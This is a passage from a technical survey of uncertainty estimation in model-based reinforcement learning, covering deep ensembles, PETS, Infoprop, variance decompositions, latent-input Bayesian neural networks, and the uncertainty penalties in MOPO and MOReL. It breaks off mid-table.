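The training loss does not constrain the predicted noise $\sigma_e^2$ away from the data, and Chua and colleagues found that it occasionally collapsed to zero or grew towards infinity there. They kept it between the lowest and highest values that the network predicted on its training data, which helped significantly.

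### Are ensembles Bayesian?

If the members were draws from a Bayesian posterior, their disagreement would estimate the posterior variance. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) argues that an ensemble approximates the posterior with a few equally weighted points, each a local maximum of the posterior. In *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*, Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020) studied ensembles whose members each get perturbed data and a perturbed prior, much like those of Osband and colleagues. They derived conditions under which every training step brings the ensemble closer to the posterior.

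Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, described both kinds of method as ways of optimising a probability distribution over weights. On this analysis, ordinary ensembles with a prior fixed in advance are not Bayesian unless their members train together, with a loss term that pushes them apart.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by fitting the prior to the data. The prior that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on networks that fit the data as well as possible. Training an ensemble finds several such networks. Since they all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the ensemble is both the prior and the exact posterior.

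The theorem is correct but gives little support for using disagreement as a measure of ignorance. Five identical copies of one best-fitting network would also satisfy it, even though their disagreement would be zero everywhere. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that many priors are equally good by their criterion, that it doesn't identify which of these gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that all of them may be too strong.

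*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) presents a more serious challenge. It analyses simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer and which have enough units to fit all the data exactly. The average of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide one. Disagreement among the members measures the expected squared gap between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide network, so it estimates the effect of adding units rather than data. Making every member wider would shrink the disagreement everywhere, even in regions with no data.

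The theory of Dern and colleagues doesn't cover resampled data or fixed random functions, and fully trained networks may behave differently. But it agrees with earlier experiments in which a single larger network that matched an ensemble's accuracy also matched the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Much of an ensemble's advantage may therefore come from better predictions. Ensembles are still worth using because they usually outperform BNNs in practice, but these results are a reason to check their disagreement against real errors before relying on it.

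### PETS

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), from Chua and colleagues, did the most to establish ensembles as transition models. It trains five networks, each on its own resample of the data. At each step, a planner proposes many action sequences and uses the ensemble to simulate 20 particles for each one. It then proposes new sequences close to those with the highest average reward, and repeats. The agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the state it reaches.

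Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a robot arm that reaches, a robot arm that pushes an object, and the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. On all four, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a leading method that uses no transition model, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah, PPO needed 125 times as much experience as PETS, and SAC, which also uses no transition model but needs less experience than PPO, needed 8 times as much. A GP did slightly better than PETS on the cart-pole but was too slow to run on the other three tasks.

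They also removed parts of the model to find out which mattered. The full ensemble was best on every task except the cart-pole. A single network that predicted its own noise came next, followed by an ensemble whose members predicted no noise, and a single plain network came last. Predicted noise and disagreement between members both helped, but the predicted noise seems to have helped at least as much. The simulators were not especially noisy, so the noise output may also have accounted for errors in the predicted means.

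PETS is no longer a leading method. On a simulated two-legged walker, the method in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) earned nearly four times the average return of PETS, but only about 20% more than MBPO, which also uses a probabilistic ensemble. The main difference is that MBPO uses its model to generate artificial experience for training a policy, so the weak point of PETS may be its planner.

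### One member per step or one per rollout

In a rollout with an ensemble, each particle can either draw a new member at random for each step or keep the same member throughout. Suppose the five members predict that an action moves the agent by 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, −0.5 and 2.5, wherever it is. If one of them is right, ten repetitions starting from 0 will take the agent to 2, 18, 10, −5 or 25. Particles that keep their member reach these places, and the variance among them is about 116. Particles that change members at every step mostly end up near 10, with a variance of about 12. Redrawing members therefore has the same flaw as PILCO, which treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent.

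Keeping the same member for each particle throughout a long rollout also lets the planner separate two sources of variance. Particles that share a member differ because of noise, while the average paths of different members differ because the members disagree. However, Chua and colleagues found that the method of generating rollouts affected performance much less than the choice of model did.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) object in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that redrawing members makes rollouts too random. This criticism seems opposite to the previous one, but the two are compatible because they concern different uses. A planner that has to work whichever member is right needs the whole range from −5 to 25. An algorithm that trains a policy on rollouts in place of real experience needs states that the real system would produce, and the real system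 doesn't switch between five laws of motion.

### Infoprop

The alternative that Frauenknecht and colleagues propose, Infoprop, tries to keep the real noise in a rollout and take out the disagreement. It treats the model as a noisy communication channel. The real next state is the signal, and the disagreement is noise that the channel adds. For one dimension of the state, each step of a rollout goes as follows:

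1. Every member predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a noise variance $\sigma_e^2$.
2. The algorithm fuses these into a single Gaussian. Its variance is $\bar\sigma^2=\big(\frac1E\sum_e 1/\sigma_e^2\big)^{-1}$, and its mean is $\bar\mu=\bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_e\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so members that predict less noise count for more.
3. It computes the disagreement around the fused mean, $v=\frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$.
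4. It picks a member at random and draws a prediction $\hat s$ from it, including noise.
5. It treats $\hat s$ as a noisy reading of the real next state and estimates that state with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with a measurement. The estimate is a Gaussian with mean $\bar\mu+K(\hat s-\bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$, where $K=\bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2+v)$.
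6. It records the entropy of this Gaussian, in bits, as the information lost in the step.
7. If the loss is too high, the rollout ends. Otherwise, the algorithm draws the next state from the Gaussian and repeats the process from there.

Fusing five independent measurements would normally divide the variance by five. Infoprop doesn't do this, because the members' errors may be related and because $\bar\sigma^2$ is meant to be the noise of the real system, which doesn't fall when engineers train more networks. With the two sets of predictions from before and a noise variance of 0.04, the steps give these values:

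| Quantity | Members nearly agree | Members differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, $v$ | 0.004 | 1.156 |
| Weight on the drawn prediction, $K$ | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Variance left after the Kalman step | 0.0036 | 0.0387 |
| Variance of next states over many Infoprop draws | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance of next states with plain sampling | 0.044 | 1.196 |

The drawn prediction mostly determines the next state when the ensemble members nearly agree. When they differ widely, it has almost no effect, and the algorithm loses about 1.7 bits more information. In both cases, the next states vary by exactly the fused noise.

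In the second case, the rollout therefore continues from near 1.0, although the members' predictions ranged from −0.5 to 2.5. The simulated states no longer reflect this disagreement, so stopping the rollout is the only protection against a bad prediction.

Infoprop applies two stopping rules to each dimension of the state separately. A rollout ends if a single step loses more information than 99% of the recorded transitions. It also ends when the total loss exceeds 100 times the first-percentile loss, which is the loss on an exceptionally accurate prediction. If every step loses twice the first-percentile loss, the rollout ends after 50 steps.

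Infoprop assumes that wherever it treats the model as reliable, the members' errors average out to zero and their predicted noise isn't too small. The example in which five members agree on 1.0 and the truth is 3.0 breaks the first assumption, and Infoprop would continue that rollout. The second assumption matters because the variance left after the Kalman step cannot exceed the predicted noise variance. With a disagreement of 1.156 and a predicted noise variance of 0.0001, the variance left is about 0.0001, which counts as a smaller loss than the 0.0036 in the table. The rule could therefore miss a region where the members differ widely but all predict almost no noise. This is a practical concern because Chua and colleagues found that predicted noise can collapse in regions away from the data.

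In experiments, Infoprop's rollouts resembled reality much more closely than those from plain sampling. On the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Infoprop produced realistic rollouts of up to 100 steps, while MBPO used 11 steps and MACURA, an earlier method that also stops when uncertainty is high, used at most 10. On the main benchmark tasks, policies trained on Infoprop's rollouts did at least as well as MACURA's and much better than MBPO's. They also consistently outperformed SAC while using a fraction of the real experience. Infoprop's rollouts were longer on average than the earlier methods' on every task except the four-legged ant, where they became shorter during training.

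On a simulated humanoid, learning became unstable towards the end, even though the rollouts still matched the real distribution. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the network estimating returns overfitted to the data. A test on the hopper also suggests that the forecasts weren't at fault. Lowering the one-step threshold from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the most accurate rollouts but unstable returns, while raising it to the 99.99th made learning steadier. More accurate simulated data therefore don't always produce a better policy. Frauenknecht and colleagues have since reported uses of Infoprop on a real robot and in safety filters.

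### Ensembles for several tasks

PETS and Infoprop both assume that all the data come from one task. Two units from the start, in a region that only the blue task has visited, a move east takes the blue agent 0.3 to the west. Given enough pooled recordings from the red and blue tasks, all five members of a plain ensemble would predict this almost identically. The same move would take a red agent about 0.16 to the east, so the prediction would be wrong by about 0.46, and the ensemble's variance would not reflect the error.

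Near the start, which both tasks have visited, half of the recorded moves go 0.3 to the east and half go 0.3 to the west. The members will again agree almost exactly, predicting a mean of 0 and a noise variance of 0.09. Nothing would then trigger Infoprop to stop a rollout in either region. Adding members doesn't help, because they all learn from the same pooled data.

The ensemble of Perez and colleagues avoids this by giving every member the hidden parameters as an input. The five networks train separately but share one posterior over each task's hidden parameters. In a new task, the networks stay fixed while the algorithm resets the posterior to the prior and refits it every ten steps. Each particle in the planner keeps one network and one draw of the hidden parameters for the whole rollout, so the spread of the particles reflects uncertainty about both.

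The pooled ensemble did badly in Perez and colleagues' experiment, as this account predicts. But their tasks also differed in which direction earned a reward, and the pooled ensemble could not represent that either. The ensembles with hidden parameters also beat PEARL when no training task had used the target direction. The best of them had separate hidden parameters for the dynamics and the reward.

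When the model has hidden parameters, the order of averaging matters. Suppose again that an action moves the agent by +1 in one of two equally likely tasks and by −1 in the other. If each of the five members first averages its prediction over the two tasks, they all predict 0 and their disagreement is 0. Comparing predictions across all combinations of member and task gives the correct variance of 1.

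The remaining problem is that even when the task is known to be red, its dynamics are unknown in the region that only the blue task has explored. The ensemble members can disagree about that combination of state and hidden parameters, but Perez and colleagues rely on random initialization and shuffled data to make them do so. If none of the five networks' predictions depend on the hidden parameters in that region, they will all predict the blue task's dynamics for the red task.

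Fixed random functions could help here, but only if they take the hidden parameters as an input. A random function of state and action alone would be useless, because training on the blue recordings would teach every member to offset it at those states for all tasks. The engineer must then choose how strongly the functions depend on the hidden parameters. In the linear case, where the method is exact, this choice plays the same role as the correlation between tasks in a GP.

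## Can noise, task uncertainty and model uncertainty be separated?

The spread of predictions across all combinations of ensemble member and task mixes task uncertainty with model uncertainty, which call for different remedies. If the arm's forecast is uncertain because the load is unknown, lifting the cube can reveal the load. If the shared model is poor at full stretch, engineers need recordings from full stretch, and lifting the cube near the base won't supply them. Neither remedy helps if the uncertainty comes from random shaking in the arm. An agent could choose between the remedies if it knew how much of the variance came from each source.

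### Dividing the variance three ways

Applying the law of total variance twice gives one term per source. With $w$ for the hidden parameters and $\theta$ for the network weights,

$$\operatorname{Var}(s')=\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb E[s'\mid w]\big)+\mathbb E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb E[s'\mid w,\theta])\big]+\mathbb E_{w,\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(s'\mid w,\theta)\big]$$

The first term comes from not knowing the task, the second from not knowing the weights once the task is known, and the third from noise. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) gives this procedure for any number of sources and notes that the identity holds for any ordering of them. Taking the weights first is therefore equally correct and leaves the noise term unchanged, but it can change the other two terms.

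The split between task and model uncertainty depends on which is taken first whenever the two interact. Suppose the wind's effect is its strength, a hidden parameter of the task, times its profile, which the shared network has learned. Strength and profile are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the variance of their product is $(1+0.25)^2-1=0.5625$. If the agent knew only the strength, its expected effect would equal the strength, so the strength alone accounts for a variance of 0.25. The profile alone also accounts for 0.25. The remaining 0.0625 comes from their interaction, because an error in the strength changes the effect more where the profile is high. The three-term formula assigns this 0.0625 to whichever source comes second. Taking the task first gives 0.25 for the task and 0.3125 for the network's weights, and taking the weights first swaps the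 two numbers.

In the terms of *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), 0.25 is the main effect of the strength and 0.3125 is its total effect. The main effect is how much the variance would fall, on average, if the agent learned the strength today. The total effect is how much variance would remain if the agent knew everything except the strength. To decide whether to test its load now, an agent needs the main effect. *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020) instead gives the interaction its own term.

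The order matters more when the interaction makes up more of the variance. In the earlier wind calculation, where one reading had almost settled the strength, the interaction was only 0.002 out of 0.287. But if strength and profile both had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the agent did not know even the sign of either, the product would have a variance of 1 and both main effects would be 0. The order would then determine which of the two was assigned all the variance. *What causes the test error?* (2020) divided the variance of a trained model's predictions among the training sample, the labels and the random initial weights. Most of the variance came from the interaction between the sample and the initial weights, so the sample appeared to dominate in one order and the initial weights in another.

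Data can also make the two sources dependent on each other. In the earlier example of the arm that accelerates more slowly than expected, one precise measurement has fixed the sum of the load's effect $u$ and the shared model's error $v$, but the motion at full stretch depends on their difference. That difference has a variance of 2 both before and after the measurement. Before it, learning either $u$ or $v$ would have removed 1 of the 2. Afterwards, learning either one would remove 1.99, because each now nearly determines the other. An engineer could therefore correctly attribute almost all of the uncertainty to either the task or the model's weights.

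### A latent input for every transition

The noise term doesn't depend on the order of the other two, but it does depend on how the model represents noise. The BNN of Depeweg and colleagues has an extra input $z$, called a latent input:

$$s'=f(s,a,z;\theta)+\epsilon,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma)$$

The model draws a new $z$ for every transition. Because $z$ passes through the whole network, it can produce noise of almost any shape. For example, the network could output one value when $z$ is positive and another when it is negative, which gives a forecast with two peaks. To predict a new transition, the model draws $z$ from its prior, since past transitions give no information about the next draw. Variation due to $z$ and $\epsilon$ counts as aleatoric, and variation due to $\theta$ as epistemic.

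A hidden parameter, such as the physiology of a simulated HIV patient, enters the network in the same way but stays fixed for a whole task. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) gives a patient's stress level as an example of a latent input, because it changes from one observation to the next.

Whether an unknown quantity is fixed or redrawn at every step determines whether the agent can learn it. Suppose the quantity has a prior variance of 1 and adds directly to the next state, along with noise of variance 0.25. If it is redrawn at every step, the predictive variance stays at 1.25 however long the agent watches. If it is fixed, ten transitions reduce its variance to 0.024 and the predictive variance to 0.27. The same unknown can therefore be noise in one model and learnable in another. *Uncertainty in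 Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies it to the coin toss, which becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

A model with only a latent input is therefore unsuited to a family of tasks. Trained on the pooled red and blue recordings near the start, it could correctly learn that a move east shifts the agent 0.3 either east or west. But it would draw the direction again at every step, so a simulated agent would switch between red and blue dynamics along the way. Real experience in the red task would never improve the model's predictions of the direction. A family of noisy tasks needs both kinds of input.

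Depeweg and colleagues split entropy as well as variance:

$$H[s'\mid s,a]-\mathbb E_\theta\big[H[s'\mid s,a,\theta]\big]=I(s';\theta)$$

The left side is the total entropy of the forecast minus the average entropy that remains when the weights are known. The right side is the mutual information, which is how much one observation of the next state should reveal about the weights.

Epistemic variance and mutual information can disagree completely. Suppose two models are equally likely, and one always predicts 0 while the other predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0, so the epistemic variance is 0 and the variance split attributes all the uncertainty to noise. Yet a single observation would show which model is right, so the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, the maximum for two candidates. Moving the two models' means further apart increases the epistemic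 variance without limit, but the mutual information cannot exceed $\ln 2$. Mutual information is suited to an agent choosing what to measure, and variance to one concerned with how far off its forecast might be.

### Choosing what to measure

Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split with active learning, in which a model chooses its own training data. In each of 150 rounds, a model selected five of 50 random inputs to be measured, then trained again from scratch. One BNN selected the inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty, while an identical BNN and a GP that assumed Gaussian noise selected those with the highest total uncertainty. The three problems were a sine curve whose noise varied with the input, data that followed $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, and wet-chicken, the river with a waterfall. The scores are average log probabilities of test data, so higher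 is better.

| Problem | BNN, epistemic uncertainty | BNN, total uncertainty | GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 | −1.92 | −2.09 |
| Two curves | −2.04 | −2.06 | −2.86 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 | −3.22 |

On wet-chicken, the BNN trained on inputs chosen by epistemic uncertainty assigned the true outcomes about 84% more probability density than the one trained on inputs chosen by total uncertainty. With varying noise, the gain was about 14%. It was negligible for the two curves, where both kinds of uncertainty rose together as the data thinned out, so both criteria selected much the same inputs. The GP's scores are little help in judging how to choose data, because its noise model could not represent these problems.

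In the first problem, epistemic uncertainty was highest where data were scarcest. Wet-chicken broke that pattern because of its dynamics. The agent is a canoeist at position $(x,y)$ on a square river with sides of 5 and a waterfall at $y=5$. The current carries the canoe towards the waterfall at a speed of $3x/5$, and turbulence adds a random shift of up to $3.5-3x/5$ in either direction. A canoeist who goes over the edge starts again at $(0,0)$.

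Epistemic uncertainty peaked beside the waterfall, and not in the corner at $x=5$ and $y=0$ where data were scarcest, because the canoe's next position changes abruptly near the waterfall. Along the bank at $x=5$, the current is 3 and the turbulence at most 0.5. The equations subtract 1 from every move, so a canoeist who doesn't paddle moves between 1.5 and 2.5 units towards the waterfall. The canoe never goes over from $y=2.5$, goes over half the time from $y=3$, and always goes over from $y=3.5$. From $y=3$, its next position is therefore either 0 or between 4.5 and 5. The model has to learn this change within a single unit of river, whereas at $y=0$ the canoe only bumps against the boundary. The total uncertainty did not show this difference between the two places.

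In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) reported a milder example. Epistemic uncertainty about the two curves fell slightly between $x=-0.5$ and $x=0.75$, close to where the curves meet, although the data became sparser. They explained this partly by saying that a forecast with two peaks takes more data to learn than a forecast with one.

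However, a method that chooses data well may still split the uncertainty in the wrong proportions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports experiments in which choosing data by mutual information worked better than choosing by total entropy, although total entropy more accurately estimated how far the uncertainty would eventually fall. This can happen because active learning only needs to rank the candidates for the next few measurements.

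### When weights and latent inputs trade places

A more serious difficulty is that different combinations of weights and latent inputs can fit the same data equally well. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. Yacoby and colleagues demonstrate it with a network that has a single unit and a single weight $\theta$. For positive inputs, it predicts $\theta(x+z)$. Now pick any positive constant $C$ and replace the weight and the latent inputs with

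$$\hat\theta=\theta/C,\qquad \hat z=(C-1)x+Cz$$

The prediction is unchanged, since $\hat\theta(x+\hat z)=\theta(x+z)$. For example, when $\theta=1$, $x=1$ and $z=0.5$, the output is 1.5. Setting $C=0.8$ changes the weight to $\hat\theta=1.25$ and the latent input to $\hat z=0.2$, but the output is still 1.5.

The two versions make different predictions on new data, because the model then draws $z$ from its prior, which removes the link between $\hat z$ and $x$. The altered model predicts a mean of $1.25x$, while the true mean is $x$. It also overestimates the noise. If $z$ has a variance of 0.25, the altered model gives the output a noise variance of 0.39.

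The prior favors the altered version. If $x^2$ averages 1, the altered latent inputs have a mean square of $0.2^2\times1+0.8^2\times0.25=0.2$, which is smaller than the true 0.25, so they are more probable under the Gaussian prior. This favors the altered version by about 0.1 nats per data point, or 100 nats after a thousand points, while the prior on the weight contributes only one term regardless of the number of points. Yacoby and colleagues prove that the most probable combination of weights and latent inputs therefore stays wrong however much data there is, and that no bounded prior on the weights prevents this. They prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

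The theorem concerns only the single most probable combination. Yacoby and colleagues say that nobody knows whether exact Bayesian inference, which averages over all the latent inputs, would also go wrong. Comparisons with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo suggest that approximate inference causes much of the problem. Depeweg and colleagues fitted their networks with a family of approximations that has a setting $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, the split into noise and ignorance resembled the Monte Carlo result. As $\alpha$ approached 0, which is ordinary variational inference, the latent inputs explained more and more of the data and the epistemic part vanished. Yacoby and colleagues later found that ordinary variational inference also failed to detect the noisy regions of the data, which Monte Carlo identified.

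Their remedy, noise-constrained approximate inference (NCAI), enforces two assumptions that the altered solutions violate, namely that $z$ is independent of $x$ and that it follows its prior. Training begins from the weights of an ordinary network with every latent input centred on 0, so that the weights have to explain the data first. The method then minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{variational}}+\lambda_1 I(x;z)+\lambda_2 D\big[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

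where $I(x;z)$ measures the dependence between inputs and latent inputs, and $D$ measures how far the inferred latent inputs, taken together, depart from their prior. Neither penalty is practical to compute exactly, so the method substitutes correlations for the first and a test of normality for the second.

On data resembling Depeweg and colleagues' sine curve with varying noise, a latent-input BNN with ordinary inference had a typical test error of 3.52, much worse than the 1.95 of a BNN without latent inputs. NCAI reduced the error to 1.93 and raised the log probability from −2.34 to −1.97. It also had a higher log probability than both alternatives on ten of eleven datasets, though some margins were small. The exception was a dataset on the energy efficiency of buildings, where the ordinary BNN scored best even though its 95% intervals contained only about 80% of the outcomes, compared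 with about 94% for NCAI.

Most of the improvement came from the starting point. On the sine data, the version without penalties did exactly as well, and on a dataset with skewed noise it achieved nearly 90% of the gain. NCAI's split was closer to the Monte Carlo result than ordinary inference's was, but it still underestimated epistemic uncertainty where data were sparse. Yacoby and colleagues advise against using the method in its current form for safety-critical applications.

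Parameters that are fixed within a task are less exposed to this problem. The altered latent input has to change with $x$ at every transition, but $w$ keeps a single value for a thousand transitions. They are less protected if each task stays in its own part of the state space, as the red and blue tasks largely do, because $w$ can then serve as a proxy for the agent's position. The small alternating updates in Killian and colleagues' algorithm guard against a related trade-off.

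### Noise and ignorance in recent transition models

Most current transition models avoid latent inputs and use probabilistic ensembles, which are simpler but need a lot of data to estimate noise well. *CAPSULE* (2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning, predicts noise from the state alone, because estimates that also depended on the action were poor when samples were few. Such a model can't represent an arm that shakes only under high torque, since it must predict the same amount of shaking for every action in a given pose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Infoprop's method of separating noise from model uncertainty to train a safety filter.

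Separating noise from ignorance matters most when an agent gets a bonus for exploring. If the bonus is the model's prediction error, an agent can collect it forever by watching something random. The bonus can instead be based on information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the model's parameters. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that such bonuses go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and rewards.

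Suppose a transition has an unknown mean with a prior variance of 1, and a noise variance of 1. The expected squared error starts at 2 and falls only to 1.01 after 100 visits, while the information gain from one more visit falls from 0.35 nats to 0.005. Caron and colleagues built a planner on this idea that substantially outperformed other methods on tasks where rewards are rare. It works with GPs or ensembles.

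The exploration bonus depends on what the model treats as noise. If a model for arms with different cubes treats the load as a latent input drawn anew for each transition, the information gain fades once the model has learned how loads vary in general. The bonus then gives the agent no incentive to lift its own cube and find out what it weighs.

### Objections to the two-way split

Frauenknecht and colleagues give the usual account, in which epistemic uncertainty vanishes with infinite data. Young, whose hidden bit is a counterexample to this, proposes three categories instead of two. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the hidden quantities are known. Sample-reducible uncertainty shrinks with more data of the same kind. Mechanism-reducible uncertainty shrinks only with data from somewhere else. An arm that has moved only near its base would have to reach farther out to reduce its mechanism-reducible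 uncertainty, because repeating the same motions reduces only the sample-reducible kind.

More data of the same kind can even slightly increase epistemic uncertainty outside the explored region. Young built a GP whose scale outside that region was unknown, and whose data inside it carried no information about that scale. As the number of data points grew from 2 to 32, the mutual information between the scale and a target outside the region rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, a tiny but statistically clear increase. An agent that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by repeating its usual motions could therefore waste all its effort.

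*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reaches a similar conclusion from decision theory. How much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss used to evaluate the forecast, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. The standard formulas include the loss only indirectly and omit the other two. The paper treats these formulas as estimates, which can be badly wrong when data are few. For example, if two recordings of the same action ended at 0 and 2, the difference might reflect large noise or two different tasks. How a model divides the uncertainty between these explanations depends mostly on its prior.

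Researchers also disagree about when epistemic uncertainty is high. *Position* describes a learner that has narrowed its candidates down to two, which make opposite predictions with complete confidence. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined by how much the candidates disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. The first definition is more useful for a transition model, because a policy that relies on the wrong one of two tasks can fail badly.

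Young's result on ensembles is the most troubling for families of tasks. He trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the hidden bit, in which a measurement at the second place matched the bit 90% of the time. The true epistemic uncertainty there was 0.368 nats throughout, but the ensemble's estimate was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end. Every network had learned the best available forecast, an even chance of either result, so their predictions matched and uncertainty about the bit was counted as noise. An ensemble whose members each assumed one value of the bit would have given the right estimate. Drawing separate hidden parameters for each particle achieves this.

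Calibration tests would not detect the mistake, because across many tasks half of the results at the second place are 0 and half are 1, as the networks predict.

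## Does the uncertainty track error when states are measured directly?

To compare a model's uncertainty with its error, we need to know the true outcome of each transition it predicts. Recorded transitions provide this only for states that some policy has visited. A search for high returns tends to find the model's mistakes in states that a policy reaches only inside the model, where no outcome has been recorded.

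A physics simulator can fill this gap. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the following procedure:

1. Train an ensemble on recorded data, then train a policy inside it.
2. Run the policy in the model and save each state, action, predicted next state and uncertainty.
3. Load each saved state and action into the simulator and advance it by one step.
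4. Compare the simulator's next state with the predicted one.

Each comparison starts from the model's own predicted state, so it measures the error of a single step without errors from earlier in the rollout. The simulators are deterministic, so the result contains no noise. The procedure works only if the state consists of measured quantities, such as joint angles and velocities, which rules out latent world models. It can't be repeated on a physical robot, because nobody can place one in mid-air at an exact velocity. Even in a simulator it is slightly imprecise, because a model can predict states that no real body could be in. Lu and colleagues therefore limited every value to between −10 and 10.

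### The penalties in MOPO and MOReL

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more, so new experience never corrects the model's mistakes. Two methods from 2020 use uncertainty to keep the policy away from those mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

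Here $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is its weight. If we follow a policy for some steps in the model and then switch to reality, each extra step in the model changes the expected return by the difference in value between the predicted next state and the real one. These differences add up to the gap between the model's return and the real return. If $u$ is never smaller than the model's error, and $\lambda$ is large enough to convert that error into lost return, the penalties add up to at least this gap, so the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return.

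Yu and colleagues prefer to measure the error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts with no overlap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theory sets $\lambda$ to 99. This measure is useless on a deterministic simulator, because the distance between a Gaussian forecast and a single exact outcome is always 1, however accurate the forecast, so the penalty would be 99 at every step. A second version of the bound uses the distance between the predicted and real next states. It requires a limit on how sharply a policy's value changes between nearby states, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

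Neither distance can be computed in practice, since both depend on the true dynamics. MOPO instead sets $u$ to the largest noise that any member of its ensemble predicts, and the engineer tunes $\lambda$. Predicted noise is a strange choice for a deterministic simulator, where the true noise is zero, but it can still work because the networks predict more noise where they fit the data badly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

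*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead of a gradual penalty. In theory, a state-action pair counts as "known" only if the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the true dynamics is guaranteed to be below a limit. Any other pair sends the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays and keeps receiving a large negative reward. In practice, the method trains four networks and treats a pair as unknown if any two of their mean predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold.

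In Kidambi and colleagues' experiments, a policy's return in this pessimistic model closely followed its real return and never exceeded it by much. This is indirect evidence that disagreement detected the most harmful errors. But Lu and colleagues found that the HALT state does not appear in the released code, which makes it harder to credit the result to the published design.

### Replacing the estimate with the true error

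If the uncertainty were a poor substitute for the error, penalising the true error should give much better policies. Yu and colleagues tested this on two half-cheetah problems. In the first, the recordings come from a policy's training. In the second, they show the half-cheetah learning to run, but the new reward is for jumping while running. The table gives average returns over six runs, with standard deviations.

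| Penalty | Running, mixed recordings | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 4,017 ± 144 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 3,577 ± 461 |
| True error | 6,984 ± 148 | 3,819 ± 136 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their estimate is successful because the gap between it and the true error is small. That is fair for jumping. For running, however, using the true error raised the average return by 9%, while using MOPO's estimate didn't raise it and only made the runs more consistent.

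The jumping result also shows that a penalty on the true error isn't the best possible, because a penalty on the predicted noise did slightly better. A large error can have no effect on the return, but a penalty on the true error still lowers the reward. The ablation therefore shows that rough estimates can produce good policies, but it can't establish how closely those estimates follow the error.

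### Six measures of uncertainty

Lu and colleagues tested this directly for six uncertainty measures, all computed from the same kind of ensemble. Two are the penalties used in MOPO and MOReL. Two more are the standard deviation and variance of the ensemble's combined forecast, which include both predicted noise and disagreement among members. The fifth is the variance of the log probabilities that the members assign to a next state drawn from one of them. The sixth is the KL divergence between one member's forecast and the combined forecast of the others.

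For the first test, Lu and colleagues used recordings from policies ranging from random to expert, training the ensemble on one set of recordings and testing it on the others. The second test used the replay procedure. They trained policies in the model for 500 iterations without a penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their rollouts in the simulator. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the squared error, averaged over the sets of recordings and 12 random seeds.

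| Measure | Half-cheetah, other policies' data | Hopper, other policies' data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
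| Variance of log probabilities | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
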